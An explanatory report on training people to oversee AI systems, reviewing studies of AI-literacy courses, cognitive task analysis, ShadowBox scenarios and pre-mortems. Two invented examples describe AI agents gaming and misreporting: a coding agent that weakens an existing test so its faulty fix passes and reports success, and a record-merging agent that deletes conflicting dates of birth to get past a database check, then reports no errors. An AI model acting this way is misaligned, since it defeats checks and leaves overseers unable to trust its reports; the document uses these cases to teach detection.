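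This experiment included an untrained group, which the trial of physicians lacked, but it doesn't fill the empty cells in the table. The effect of a short text on teenagers may be weak evidence about the effect of 20 hours of instruction on doctors. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers should not assume a general course has a positive effect, or even zero effect, until they have measured it.

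Some failures also depend on what the user says, which makes a general warning even harder to apply. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with its user, in a task where people ranked items for survival. The chatbot's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's own mistakes, and the AI-literacy intervention had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings. Users whose mistakes are repeated may take the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, and the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't mention that the mistake may be their own.

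### Knowing how it works without knowing where it fails

Perhaps people need a better understanding of how the AI works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight*. They gave 48 people who knew little about such tools up to 20 minutes each to write a job cover letter. Whenever a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers had it insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

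Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the language model generated suggestions, how the software filtered them, and how the text on the page affected them. The researchers call the first group's mental model functional and the second group's structural. The second group showed a better understanding of the mechanism on a short quiz.

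This group's letters contained more errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and its members accepted more flawed suggestions for each word they wrote. The researchers had expected the opposite on both counts. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone showed no reliable difference.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study that loosely fits this idea. People with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. But the study compared existing groups, so it can't show that learning about AI caused the overconfidence.

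The writing experiment provides only limited evidence. The researchers' eight-person pilot had the opposite result, with flawed suggestions making up 22% of those accepted in the functional group and 11% in the structural group. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. Further analysis did not find that native language explained the acceptance of flawed suggestions, but with 24 people in each group it could have missed a real effect. The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory, and the difference in the share that contained errors was not statistically significant.

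Even so, the experiment found no sign that understanding the mechanism helped participants detect errors. There was little reason to expect it to, because the longer video explained how the model predicted a likely continuation, while the mistakes came from a separate step that the researchers had added. Telling participants that two in five suggestions contained a mistake, usually near the beginning, would have been far more useful and taken a few seconds. Interviews suggest that most participants noticed mistakes anyway, so some may have needed a reason to go back and fix the text more than a warning.

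### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a school in France. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. For practice, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

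Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. Both groups accepted complete prompts at about the same rate. When trained pupils used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also tracked the quality of the prompt more closely. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils.

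The workshop differed from the Estonian text in more than length. It taught pupils that a chatbot tends to answer badly when the prompt omits something important, a weakness they could recognise before they saw the answer. This is close to a failure mode in the sense used here, and the later test covered exactly this weakness with new problems. The pupils also had to act on what they noticed, and reading a text gives no practice in that.

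The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who took it missed the test. Trained pupils scored higher at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Clerc and colleagues think that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on a problem once they had noticed it. They did not collect the conversations, so the study doesn't show directly how many specific errors the pupils caught.

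### Pointing to the suspect case

The Lahore researchers next tried giving physicians information about the AI's accuracy in individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone's advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

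Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light, but only the light could indicate which recommendation to doubt. All of the physicians had taken AI training, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from the training.

How well the light would work outside the trial depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer, but they are less likely to spot one they would make themselves. The physician would then see a reassuring green light beside the wrong diagnosis.

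## Cognitive task analysis and the Cognitive Tutorial

The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations were questionable but not what might be wrong with them. People who have worked with a system for a long time often know its typical mistakes. Cognitive task analysis uses structured interviews and observation to identify what these experts notice and how they decide, so that a trainer can teach others to do the same.

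A paper from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes what can happen when operators lack this knowledge. Patriot air-defence crews were working where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The radar sometimes produced spurious hits and misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. The crews' training had not adequately prepared them to recognise these errors, and their displays did not show how uncertain an identification was. The crews' trust in the system contributed to the shooting down of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

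### How the interviews work

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders make quick decisions, developed much of cognitive task analysis. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists its main techniques.

The analyst begins by choosing experts who have seen the AI system's output often enough to have noticed its mistakes. Professional experience alone is not enough, because a radiologist with 20 years' experience may have used a particular AI program for only a week. Several experts are preferable to one, since each will have seen different failures.

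The central interview follows the critical decision method, in which expert and interviewer go through one non-routine incident several times. The expert first tells the story. The interviewer then builds a timeline and marks the points where the expert made a judgement or could have acted differently. On the next pass, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard at each point, what it suggested, and which other explanations or actions the expert considered. On the last pass, the interviewer poses hypothetical changes to the facts to find out what would have led to a different decision and where a beginner would have gone wrong. The method uses a real incident because recalling one can bring back details that experts have never put into words, whereas they tend to repeat the manual when asked for general advice.

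One incident covers only a few situations, so the analyst may add a knowledge audit, a set of questions organised around the kinds of knowledge that distinguish experts. An interviewer might ask what newcomers overlook, which shortcuts save time, and when the expert's own judgement conflicted with what the equipment indicated.

The analyst then collects the cues from all the interviews in an inventory and fills in a cognitive requirements table, which organises the findings under the headings a course designer needs. For each difficult judgement, the table might list the cues, the usual mistake and the expert's strategy. Each row can become a training scenario.

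### An interview about a coding agent

In an invented example, the interviewer asks a software engineer about a time when a coding agent's work looked fine but wasn't. The engineer remembers a bug that sent some customers two invoices for one order. The agent proposed a fix and reported that all the tests passed.

According to the timeline, the engineer read the note, then read the main change, which looked right, and nearly approved it. Then the engineer glanced at the list of changed files and saw that the agent had also edited an existing test. The old test required exactly one invoice per order, and the new one required at least one. When the engineer ran the old test on the new code, the test failed.

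The interviewer now asks why the edited test stood out. The engineer explains that a bug fix should make the code satisfy the existing tests, so the agent had no obvious reason to edit one. The engineer had considered whether the old test was wrong and ruled that out by checking the company's invoicing policy. If the task had been to change that policy, an edited test would have been normal. A new colleague would probably have seen that the tests passed and approved the change.

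In the knowledge audit, the engineer recalls two similar cases, both after the agent's first fix had failed. The trainer now has a cue and an action to teach. If an agent asked to fix a bug has edited an existing test, the overseer should run the original test on the new code. The lesson should also include a legitimate edit, or trainees may learn to reject every change to a test.

So far the rule rests on one engineer's memory of three incidents. The trainer could check it by comparing 100 of the agent's bug fixes that include an edited test with 100 that don't. If 40 of the first group and 8 of the second are faulty, the cue is well worth teaching. If the numbers are 10 and 8, the engineer has probably remembered some vivid incidents that don't amount to a pattern.

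### Evidence from other kinds of training

In 2013, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined the results of studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training whose content came from other sources. They found a large average advantage, with a Hedges's g of 0.871. Leaving aside a small correction for sample size, this measure is

g = (average score with the method − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

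If the comparison group averages 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.871 means the other group averages about 68.7. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee in that group would do better than about 81% of the comparison group.

The average effect comes from relatively few studies, and the effect varied substantially with the type of analysis and the setting, so the average is a poor forecast for any one course. The result supports interviewing experts to find out what to teach about a job in general. But knowing how an AI system fails is different from being skilled at one's own work, so the result doesn't establish that experts can describe those failures well enough for others to anticipate them.

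### From human experts to AI systems

Klein and the psychologist Shane Mueller applied these ideas to software well before the current generation of AI, in *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools* (2011). A later paper from the same line of work, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), recommends tutorials built from cases that show both how a system works and how it does not, so that users learn where it is competent.

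In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, Hoffman, Miller, Klein, Mueller and colleagues (2023) argue that trainers need to know how an AI system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Examples of failure can correct a learner's mental model, especially when the system fails in a way that no human would. But they warn that such examples may help only people who already know what normal behaviour looks like. For others, a series of failures may only be frustrating and give them a reason to distrust the system.

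Klein's team calls its set of tools for AI users AIQ, short for Artificial Intelligence Quotient. According to ShadowBox's *AIQ*, the tools include a tutorial for users, scales for measuring the quality of a system's explanations, and a scorecard for developers. ShadowBox is a training company named after the scenario method that the next section covers.

One of the tools, the Mental Model Matrix, came out of a field study of eight control-panel operators in the petrochemical industry. According to ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, the researchers had defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. The operators also knew how their systems failed, how to work around the failures and where people got confused, so the researchers added all three to the definition. Eight plant operators are a narrow basis for a theory of AI oversight, but the additions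 are sensible, since an overseer who knows a failure mode but no workaround can only reject the output.

The table applies the matrix's four questions to machine translation, the example in ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*. The failures and the workaround come from sample rules in Linja's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Explicit Rule Learning*. The other two answers are illustrations.

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
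|---|---|---|
| System | How does it work? It produces a likely translation from patterns in existing texts. | How does it fail? It may mistranslate slang, cultural references and specialist terms, or render an idiom word for word. |
| User | How do I make it work? Avoid slang, and define specialist terms before translating. | How do I get confused? A fluent sentence seems accurate, especially to someone who can't read the original. |

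A trainer can give the empty matrix to users and compare their answers with those of experienced colleagues. The gaps show what to cover in the Cognitive Tutorial, which ShadowBox describes as something between an instruction manual and a training module. The tutorial is meant to correct users' misconceptions and to teach them more quickly what they would otherwise learn on the job: how to operate the system, what its limits are, which workarounds experts use and which errors users are likely to encounter. ShadowBox notes that many people can operate machine translation software but know little about how and why it makes mistakes.

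The tutorial has no fixed format. Linja lists several options, including walkthroughs, cheat sheets, exercises in which users deliberately provoke errors, and new problems followed by an expert's solution.

ShadowBox offers the toolkit as a service and lists increasing the adoption of AI systems first among its aims. That aim is reasonable where people reject useful tools, but an employer may instead want overseers to catch more errors. ShadowBox gives no figures on whether the tutorial achieves either aim.

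### Stated rules against examples

Linja's dissertation provides the most direct test, though it is not an independent check on the tutorial because Mueller supervised it. It develops a form of the tutorial called Explicit Rule Learning. Trainees first study a card with an "if… then" rule about the system's behaviour, pictures of cases where the rule holds and where it doesn't, and a number showing how often it is right. They then predict the system's output on practice cases. After each answer, they learn whether they were right and how the rule applied.

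The first four experiments used a linear support vector machine, a simple program that sorts images by drawing straight boundaries between classes, to identify handwritten digits. The program was right on 89.2% of test images, but Linja chose images for the experiments so that the program misread half of them, and told the students so. The students had to predict the program's answers, and guessing would have been right half the time.

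In the first experiment, 58 students saw 40 examples for each pair of digits before being tested on it. Each set of examples showed correct classifications, errors or both. Students scored between 51% and 56%, with the lowest score after sets without errors. The students had barely learned anything, perhaps because Linja had picked the examples without regard to any pattern.

For the later experiments, Linja searched the program's output for patterns. For example, the program often misread a 4 with a closed top as a 9 and a 0 with a gap as a 6. Linja then counted how often each pattern held and made rule cards for the most reliable ones. The next group of 51 students scored 65% without training, 69% after seeing examples and 73% after practice with feedback, whether or not they had first studied a card.

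Linja then removed duplicate images and any that could fit more than one rule. The table shows the results of the last two experiments with digits. In each experiment, every student received every type of training it tested, with a different pair of digits for each type.

| Training | Third experiment (45 students) | Fourth experiment (46 students) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% |
| Examples, without feedback | 81% | Not tested |
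| Rule card only | Not tested | 85% |
| Practice with feedback only | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 92% | 91% |

Linja concludes that explicit rules work better than examples. A stated rule probably helps, but these experiments don't show that it helps much more than well-chosen examples do. Students taught with the full method clearly did better than those who saw only examples, by 92% to 81%, but the examples-only students never learned whether their guesses were right. The "practice only" students did get feedback, but it explained which rule applied, so they were learning rules too. The closest comparison is between students given only the rule card and students given only examples, since neither group got feedback. They scored 85% and 81%, but they were different students in different experiments, and the card itself contained examples.

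The high scores also depend on the choice of images. The program read 78 of 100 zeros with a gap as 6s and 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0s, so someone who applied the rule to all 200 would have been right (78 + 60) ÷ 200 = 69% of the time. Students could do much better than that partly because Linja had replaced images that fit neither the examples nor the rules. Each pair of digits also had a second rule, which may have helped. In the terms of the Marvin game, the students learned a cleaner error boundary than the program really had.

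At work, most outputs would be right. Suppose the program misreads 108 of 1,000 digits, in line with its usual accuracy. An overseer whose predictions are 92% accurate, on right and wrong outputs alike, would catch about 99 of the errors and reject about 71 correct readings. At the untrained accuracy of 73%, the overseer would catch about 79 errors and reject about 241 correct readings. Training would therefore improve both figures, unlike the imaginary course A, but about two in five of the trained overseer's rejections would still be wrong. The benefit would presumably be smaller on images that Linja had not selected.

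### Predicting a self-driving car

In the fifth experiment, Linja applied the method to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which steers the car while a human driver supervises. Linja had no access to the car or its developers and used drivers' social media posts from the first six weeks of a wider test release that began in October 2021. An earlier study had divided the posts into 273 statements and sorted them by theme. Linja chose four problems that were common or dangerous and revealed something general about the system.

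One rule was that the car tends to drive in the middle of a residential road with no painted lines, so the supervising driver may have to steer right when another car approaches. Linja suggested that the software treated the kerbs as the edges of its lane. It wasn't feasible to count how often the car did this, so the card showed a yellow light, meaning medium frequency and danger.

Each of 47 students, all licensed drivers, learned two of the four rules and took a test on all four. They watched 12 videos that each stopped at a critical moment, then wrote down what they thought the car would do next. Scores were 30% higher on the rules they had learned.

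The students were not driving, so the experiment measured only whether they could foresee the car's behaviour. A frozen picture also alerts people that something is about to happen, whereas a real driver has to notice missing road markings after an uneventful hour. The comparison group had no training, so the experiment can't show whether the rule cards work better than the same videos without rules. The students also took the test right after the lesson. Even so, the test resembles oversight more closely than digit tasks do, and the rules described failures that drivers had reported on real roads.

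The students' average trust in the system fell from 3.07 before training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. Of the 13 students Linja interviewed, four were more likely to buy such a car, four felt the same and five were less likely. Linja treats the loss of trust as a harm that later successes might repair. But if the students had expected too much of the car, lower trust was an improvement. A seller might still hesitate to offer such a lesson, which is one reason an employer may have to write its own.

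### Who knows how a new model fails?

Cognitive task analysis depends on people who have already learned how the system fails, and a company may have no such people when it first installs a newly released model.

Linja's experience suggests that the wait need not be long. The posts covered six weeks, and Linja took less than six weeks to go from first encountering the system to finishing the training material. But many drivers were using the same car and discussing it in public. A hospital with three radiologists and confidential records would collect incidents far more slowly. If the vendor replaced the model every three months, even a six-week wait would leave the staff untrained for about half the time each version was in use.

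A second problem, which interviewing more users doesn't solve, is that people can only report failures they have noticed. A driver can hardly miss a car in the middle of the road, but a reviewer who approved a subtly wrong summary of a contract has no incident to recall. Nor do the engineer's colleagues if the agent loosened tests that none of them reopened. Interviews therefore favour conspicuous failures, while overseers most need help with inconspicuous ones. Asking experts about mistakes that were discovered only later would recover some of these.

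Interviews with users of the previous model are another possible source, but some of the rules they suggest will be out of date. One of Linja's sample rules warns that a translation program may turn "She caught a cold" into the equivalent of "She captured a cold". A current language model would translate that sentence correctly, so an overseer who still watched for such errors would be wasting effort.

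None of Linja's rules came from a critical decision interview. The digit rules came from inspecting the program's output, and the driving rules came from public posts. The experiments are therefore evidence that people can use rules about a machine's failures once somebody has found them. The meta-analysis supports expert interviews as a source of training content, but not specifically for AI failures. To test whether such interviews help people anticipate AI failures, researchers could interview experienced overseers, teach new overseers what they said, and then test the new overseers on the model's naturally occurring errors.

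Until a model has experienced users, interviewers can still learn how experts in the field check an answer, whoever produced it. The engineer's cue about edited tests might disappear with the agent's next version, but running the original test on the new code would still expose a faulty fix, even if the agent hid the problem in some other way.

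## ShadowBox: learning from an expert panel's reasons

Interviews with experienced users can produce a list of cues and checks, but an overseer also has to judge which ones matter in a given case. ShadowBox is a method for training that judgement. Trainees make a series of choices in a realistic scenario, then compare their reasons with those of experts who faced the same choices.

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised the method for a 2008 master's thesis. He wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks, that they could not expect to learn about on the job. The overseer of a fairly reliable AI system has a similar problem, because months may pass between serious failures. Klein met Hintze that year and developed the method further. The company named after it now sells the training.

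### The procedure

Klein and Borders (2016) describe the method in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. Before the course, a panel of experts works through a scenario, ranks the options at each decision point and explains the rankings. The trainer combines the experts' rankings into one and summarizes their reasons.

The trainee then works through the same scenario, which pauses at each decision point for a question, such as what to do, which goal to put first, which cue to watch or what information to look for. The trainee ranks the options, usually three to six, and writes the reasons in a small box. The box gave the method its name, and the limited space forces people to pick out what they think is important.

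The trainee sees the panel's ranking and reasons only after that. People enjoy finding out whether they matched the experts, but Klein and Borders think most of the learning comes from the last step, when trainees write down what they missed that the experts noticed. A 1950 study by Bloom and Broder inspired this step. They gave struggling students transcripts of successful students thinking aloud during a test, and let them work out for themselves what the successful students did differently. The struggling students' scores improved.

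When the panel's experts disagreed, Hintze tried to resolve the disagreement and, where that failed, added the dissenting answer as a "minority view" to show trainees that more than one answer was reasonable.

Trainees can work alone or in a group with a trainer, according to ShadowBox's *User Manual* (2021). Klein and Borders believe that an older exercise, the tactical decision game, teaches more than ShadowBox when a skilled facilitator runs it for a small group, although they have no data on this. The advantage of ShadowBox is that trainees can use it without a facilitator.

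### A scenario for the overseer of an AI agent

In an invented example, a housing association uses an AI agent to merge duplicate tenant records. The agent is allowed to merge records that clearly belong to the same person, but must leave doubtful cases to staff. After an hour, it reports that it has merged 600 pairs without errors. The overseer has 20 minutes to check the work and must decide where to start.

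In the next part of the story, the agent has left only 3 doubtful cases to staff, compared with 40 in a similar batch last month. According to the log, the database refused some merges because the dates of birth differed. The agent deleted one of the two dates and tried again, and the merge went through. At noon, the rent system will send out letters based on the merged records.

The table shows how a panel of five experienced overseers might answer.

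| Question | Panel's ranking | Panel's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What would you check first? | 1. Pairs whose original dates of birth differed<br>2. The cases left to staff<br>3. Twenty merges chosen at random<br>4. The agent's summary | A father and son may share a name and an address. A small random sample could easily miss them. |
| Which cue matters most? | 1. The deleted dates of birth<br>2. The small number of doubtful cases<br>3. The report of no errors | Deleting a date defeats the check that would have caught a mistake, so the report of no errors means little. |
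| What would you do now? | 1. Pause the agent and delay the letters<br>2. Restore last night's backup<br>3. Tell the agent to stop deleting dates and let it continue<br>4. Let it finish, then review | Pausing prevents further damage, while restoring the backup would erase the changes staff have made this morning. *Minority view (one expert):* restore the backup at once, because staff are already using the merged records. |

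Suppose a trainee starts with the random sample and writes that it is the fairest test. If 12 of the 600 merges are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about two times in three, since (1 − 20/600)¹² ≈ 0.67. After reading the panel's reasons, the trainee notes, "They looked where a mistake was most likely, but I treated every merge as equally risky." The trainee agrees with the panel about the deleted dates but differs from it by choosing to correct the agent and let it continue, so they match on one of three decisions.

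### Unlearning a flawed mental model

Klein and Baxter (2006) set out the theory behind this kind of training in *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, before they knew of Hintze's method. They argue that people interpret new evidence in the light of their existing beliefs about what causes what, so a flawed mental model can survive a good deal of evidence against it. They reject the idea that people acquire judgement by accumulating facts.

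The trainee in the example may believe an agent that reports no errors has followed its instructions. If so, the trainee might see the deleted dates and assume the agent was correcting typos. Klein and Baxter call such arguments knowledge shields. A lecture on the agent's weaknesses would teach the trainee a new fact but might not change the belief about error reports.

According to the theory, people have to lose confidence in their old mental model before they will adopt a better one. Klein and Baxter call this unlearning, and they expect it to happen in jumps. They also expect it to become harder with experience, because a more sophisticated mental model makes it easier to explain away anomalies. If they are right, someone who has supervised an agent for two years without incident may need to see a more striking failure than a newcomer would before revising their mental model of the agent.

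Klein and Baxter describe a two-day course that DiBello and colleagues developed for managers. On the first day, the managers ran a simulation of their business, designed to make them fail in the same way they were failing at work. On the second day, they tried again. The Berlin students who practised with missed alarms had a similar experience, which may be why practice worked better than a warning.

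This is still mostly a hypothesis. Klein and Baxter knew of no research on unlearning in individuals. Klein and Borders later saw some trainees discover flaws in their mental models, but the study's statistics compare average scores on the first and last scenarios, so they can't show whether changes were sudden or gradual.

### Three evaluations

Klein and Borders report Hintze's evaluation and two of their own. In each, trainees completed four scenarios in a single session or day.

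| | Fire officers | Marines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the panel's answers | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Did not see them | 15 | 31 | No such group |
| Time taken | One day | About 3 hours | 47 minutes on average |
| Score on first scenario, with feedback | Not taken into account | 46% | 48% |
| Score on last scenario, with feedback | 86.9 | 59% | 58% |
| Score on last scenario, without feedback | 73.6 | 44% | No such group |

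Hintze's trainees had become lieutenants within the previous year, and the experts were officers with at least 15 years' service. The 13.3-point gap on the last scenario was statistically significant (p < 0.001). But Hintze didn't adjust for starting scores, so one group may have been better from the beginning. Hintze also led a classroom discussion, so good teaching may explain part of the gain.

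Klein and Borders wanted to know whether the method would work without such a teacher. Their scenarios involved tense encounters with civilians, such as calming a crowd after Marines had accidentally shot three children. The lesson was to try to gain people's trust as well as staying safe. The score was

agreement = decisions where the trainee's first choice matched the panel's ÷ all decisions

which would give the trainee in the housing example 1/3, or 33%. The trainees also predicted what the panel would choose, but the score used only what they said they would do themselves. This makes it a little less likely that they were just giving the answers they thought the trainers wanted.

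Marines who saw the panel's answers improved from 46% to 59%, a relative gain of 28%. Klein and Borders also say these Marines outscored the comparison group by 28%, but 59% is about 34% more than the comparison group's 44%. Both relative percentages make the effect sound bigger than it was. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so a gain of 13 percentage points amounts to about half a decision per scenario. Klein and Borders also report 59 participants, although the group sizes add up to 60.

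The comparison group got worse. According to Klein and Borders, 14 of these Marines improved by an average of 17 points and 17 declined by an average of 30, which works out to an average drop of about 9 points, from roughly 53% to 44%. If the group's average had stayed the same, the final gap would have been about 6 points instead of 15. These Marines had spent three hours writing reasons by hand without feedback, so they may have become tired or careless. Feedback may have helped the other group partly by keeping them interested.

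The assignment to groups was not ideal either, because everyone who saw the panel's answers was at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, while about half of the comparison group was at Camp Pendleton in California. Klein and Borders found no significant difference between the two bases.

The soldiers used tablets and improved from 48% to 58%, a relative gain of 21%, but ten of the 30 got worse. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the panel's answers and how much from practice. All the soldiers also did the scenarios in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from the last scenario being easier, although the Marines had found the first and last about equally hard.

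### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure agreement with a panel on the day of the training. Nobody tested the trainees weeks later or observed them at work, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement translates into job performance. They also had a commercial interest, since both were affiliated with ShadowBox, the company that sells the method. The company's case study, *Training Military Personnel to Be "Good Strangers"*, counts 89 people as trained, including the Marines who never saw the panel's answers.

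The choice of panel is a more basic problem. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and excluded five because their answers did not fit the trust-building approach the course was meant to teach. The five had extensive combat experience but had done little cooperative work with civilians, so there was good reason to exclude them. But excluding them means a trainee could raise the score by adopting the designers' view, whether or not that view leads to better results.

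All four scenarios also taught the same lesson, so a Marine who realized that the experts preferred to build trust could apply this to every decision. Similarly, an overseer who learned to choose "stop the agent" in every scenario might score well without getting any better at telling when the agent was wrong.

The company's later experience supports some of these doubts. Klein, Borders, Newsome and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive skills training*, report that when they built scenarios around a specific change of mindset, the questions tended to have obvious right answers and trainees learned to game the exercise. They also found that an insight from one scenario didn't necessarily help with the next. They wanted to measure performance at work, but their clients often couldn't say which employees were doing their jobs well.

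### Later evaluations, and the first uses with AI

In its *Case Studies*, the company ShadowBox reports favourable results from a 2017 test with a police academy's graduating class. It also developed 23 scenarios for child welfare workers, and reports that the two agencies that adopted them settled on monthly small-group meetings with a skilled facilitator. This arrangement gives up some of the savings the method was supposed to bring.

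The most substantial use outside the company is a version for doctors in Scotland, described in *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026). The doctors watch videos of experienced colleagues treating conditions such as septic shock and stop to discuss each step. Between February and June 2025, the programme ran 36 sessions and collected comments from 95 doctors. Most liked the format and found it less stressful than acting out an emergency themselves. They could also criticise the expert in the video without embarrassing a colleague in the room. But the evaluation relied on comments from learners and teachers, so it doesn't show whether the doctors made better decisions afterwards.

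No published trial appears to have tested ShadowBox scenarios with overseers of AI. The company's announcement of its AI tools doesn't list them.

The nearest adaptation is ShadowBox Lite, which *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) recommends for finding out how people understand an AI system. The user reads an explanation of how something works, lists what is right and wrong with it, and compares the list with an expert's. In the article's example, the user reads about a car's cruise control and doubts that the device detects the engine's speed. According to the article, the exercise is a quick way to reveal a user's mental model but may not reveal all of it. A trainer could use the exercise with a claim about failures, such as "The agent makes mistakes only when its instructions are unclear".

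### When to use a panel and when to use the answer

Whether to pause the housing association's agent is a good question for a panel because it involves a trade-off among further damage, delayed letters and lost work, and no later discovery will settle it completely. Even if the agent's merges all turn out to be correct, pausing it may still have been sensible given the deleted dates. In that case, feedback on the outcome alone would teach the trainee that pausing was a mistake.

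The trainer can partly settle what to check first by having someone go through all 600 merges and count how many errors an overseer would find in 20 minutes with each approach. If checking the dates of birth finds 9 errors and a random sample finds none, that result is more convincing than the agreement of five experts.

Klein and Baxter would object that learning the outcome rarely tells people what to do differently. Glasgow and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work in which people saw an image classifier's results but did not learn to predict how well it would perform. But a trainer can give both the answer and a reason for it, as Linja did successfully in the digit experiments. Researchers could give overseers the same scenarios with the panel's reasons, the true outcomes, both or neither, then measure their sensitivity on new outputs a few weeks later.

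Disagreement also means something different when the experts are judging an AI model. Two fire officers may have equally good reasons for different tactics, but two overseers who disagree about whether an agent deletes inconvenient data can't both be right. One of them may have used the agent for a different task or in an earlier version. Presenting one overseer's answer as a minority view would treat the disagreement as a matter of judgement, when it should be settled by testing the agent. Agreement isn't reliable evidence either, because the whole panel may have approved the same kind of error without noticing.

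The trainer can at least choose the panel carefully. Klein, Borders, Newsome and colleagues found that organisations often nominate people for their years of experience rather than their skill. With AI, the trainer could test skill directly by having candidates review 100 past outputs whose errors are already known, then pick the candidates with the highest d′. This would show that the chosen experts can recognise the model's failures. The military panel had no comparable way to demonstrate its skill.

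Like the edited tests, the course should include harmless cases. In one scenario, the agent might delete a date of birth of 1 January 1900 that a clerk had entered as a placeholder.

The type of question also matters. Klein and Borders found that social workers tended to follow the official guidelines when asked to choose an action, while questions about priorities and cues showed a much sharper difference between highly skilled workers and others. Asking an overseer "Which line of this log worries you most?" may therefore be better than asking "Would you approve this?"

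Even in a well-worded question, an option such as "the deleted dates of birth" saves the trainee from having to find them in the log. Klein and Borders acknowledge that fixed options act as strong prompts, and they describe a video version that avoids this. Trainees click whenever they see something important, explain why, and later compare the time, place and reason for each click with the experts'. An overseer could do the same with an agent's unedited log, most of which would be routine. The overseer would then also have to notice what is important, which some of the Berlin students failed to do.

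## Pre-mortems: imagining that the system has already failed

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Unlike cognitive task analysis and ShadowBox, this doesn't depend on people who have already seen the system go wrong, so a company can hold a pre-mortem before it switches on a new AI system. The experiments on pre-mortems concern plans for flu outbreaks, password changes and torpedoes, not AI, so they are only indirect evidence about overseers.

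### From "might" to "did"

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps of a pre-mortem. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

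*The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service (NWS) summary of an earlier version, adds a step that suits oversight. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list and considers whether any of the problems are starting to appear.

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team that the project has already failed and asks why, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. This wording makes criticism easier, because anyone who names a weakness is only answering the question. Klein describes a team preparing algorithms for military air-campaign planners. One member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

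The wording may also change what people think of. According to the NWS summary, people who worry about a plan still tend to assume that it will work, which limits the flaws they consider. The alternative is to imagine that a future event has already happened and then explain it, which psychologists call *prospective hindsight*. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, report the organisational theorist Karl Weick's speculation that treating an event as past requires a person to picture at least one way it could have come about, which brings similar experiences to mind.

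### More reasons

Klein cites only one piece of research, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This figure appears in many descriptions of the method, but it misstates the paper's result.

*The premortem*, by Collins, describes a study that compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. Imagining the event as certain increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30%, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. A short online guide, *The pre-mortem*, says the reasons were also more specific, but Collins does not mention this.

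Rollier and Turner gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks, one with a scenario set in the future and one with a scenario told as if it had already happened. The planners wrote more planning statements for the scenario told as past, and their plans for it received higher ratings overall. Some planners made much better use of the technique than others. A high rating doesn't show that a plan anticipated the right problems, since nobody could know what would go wrong in an imaginary company.

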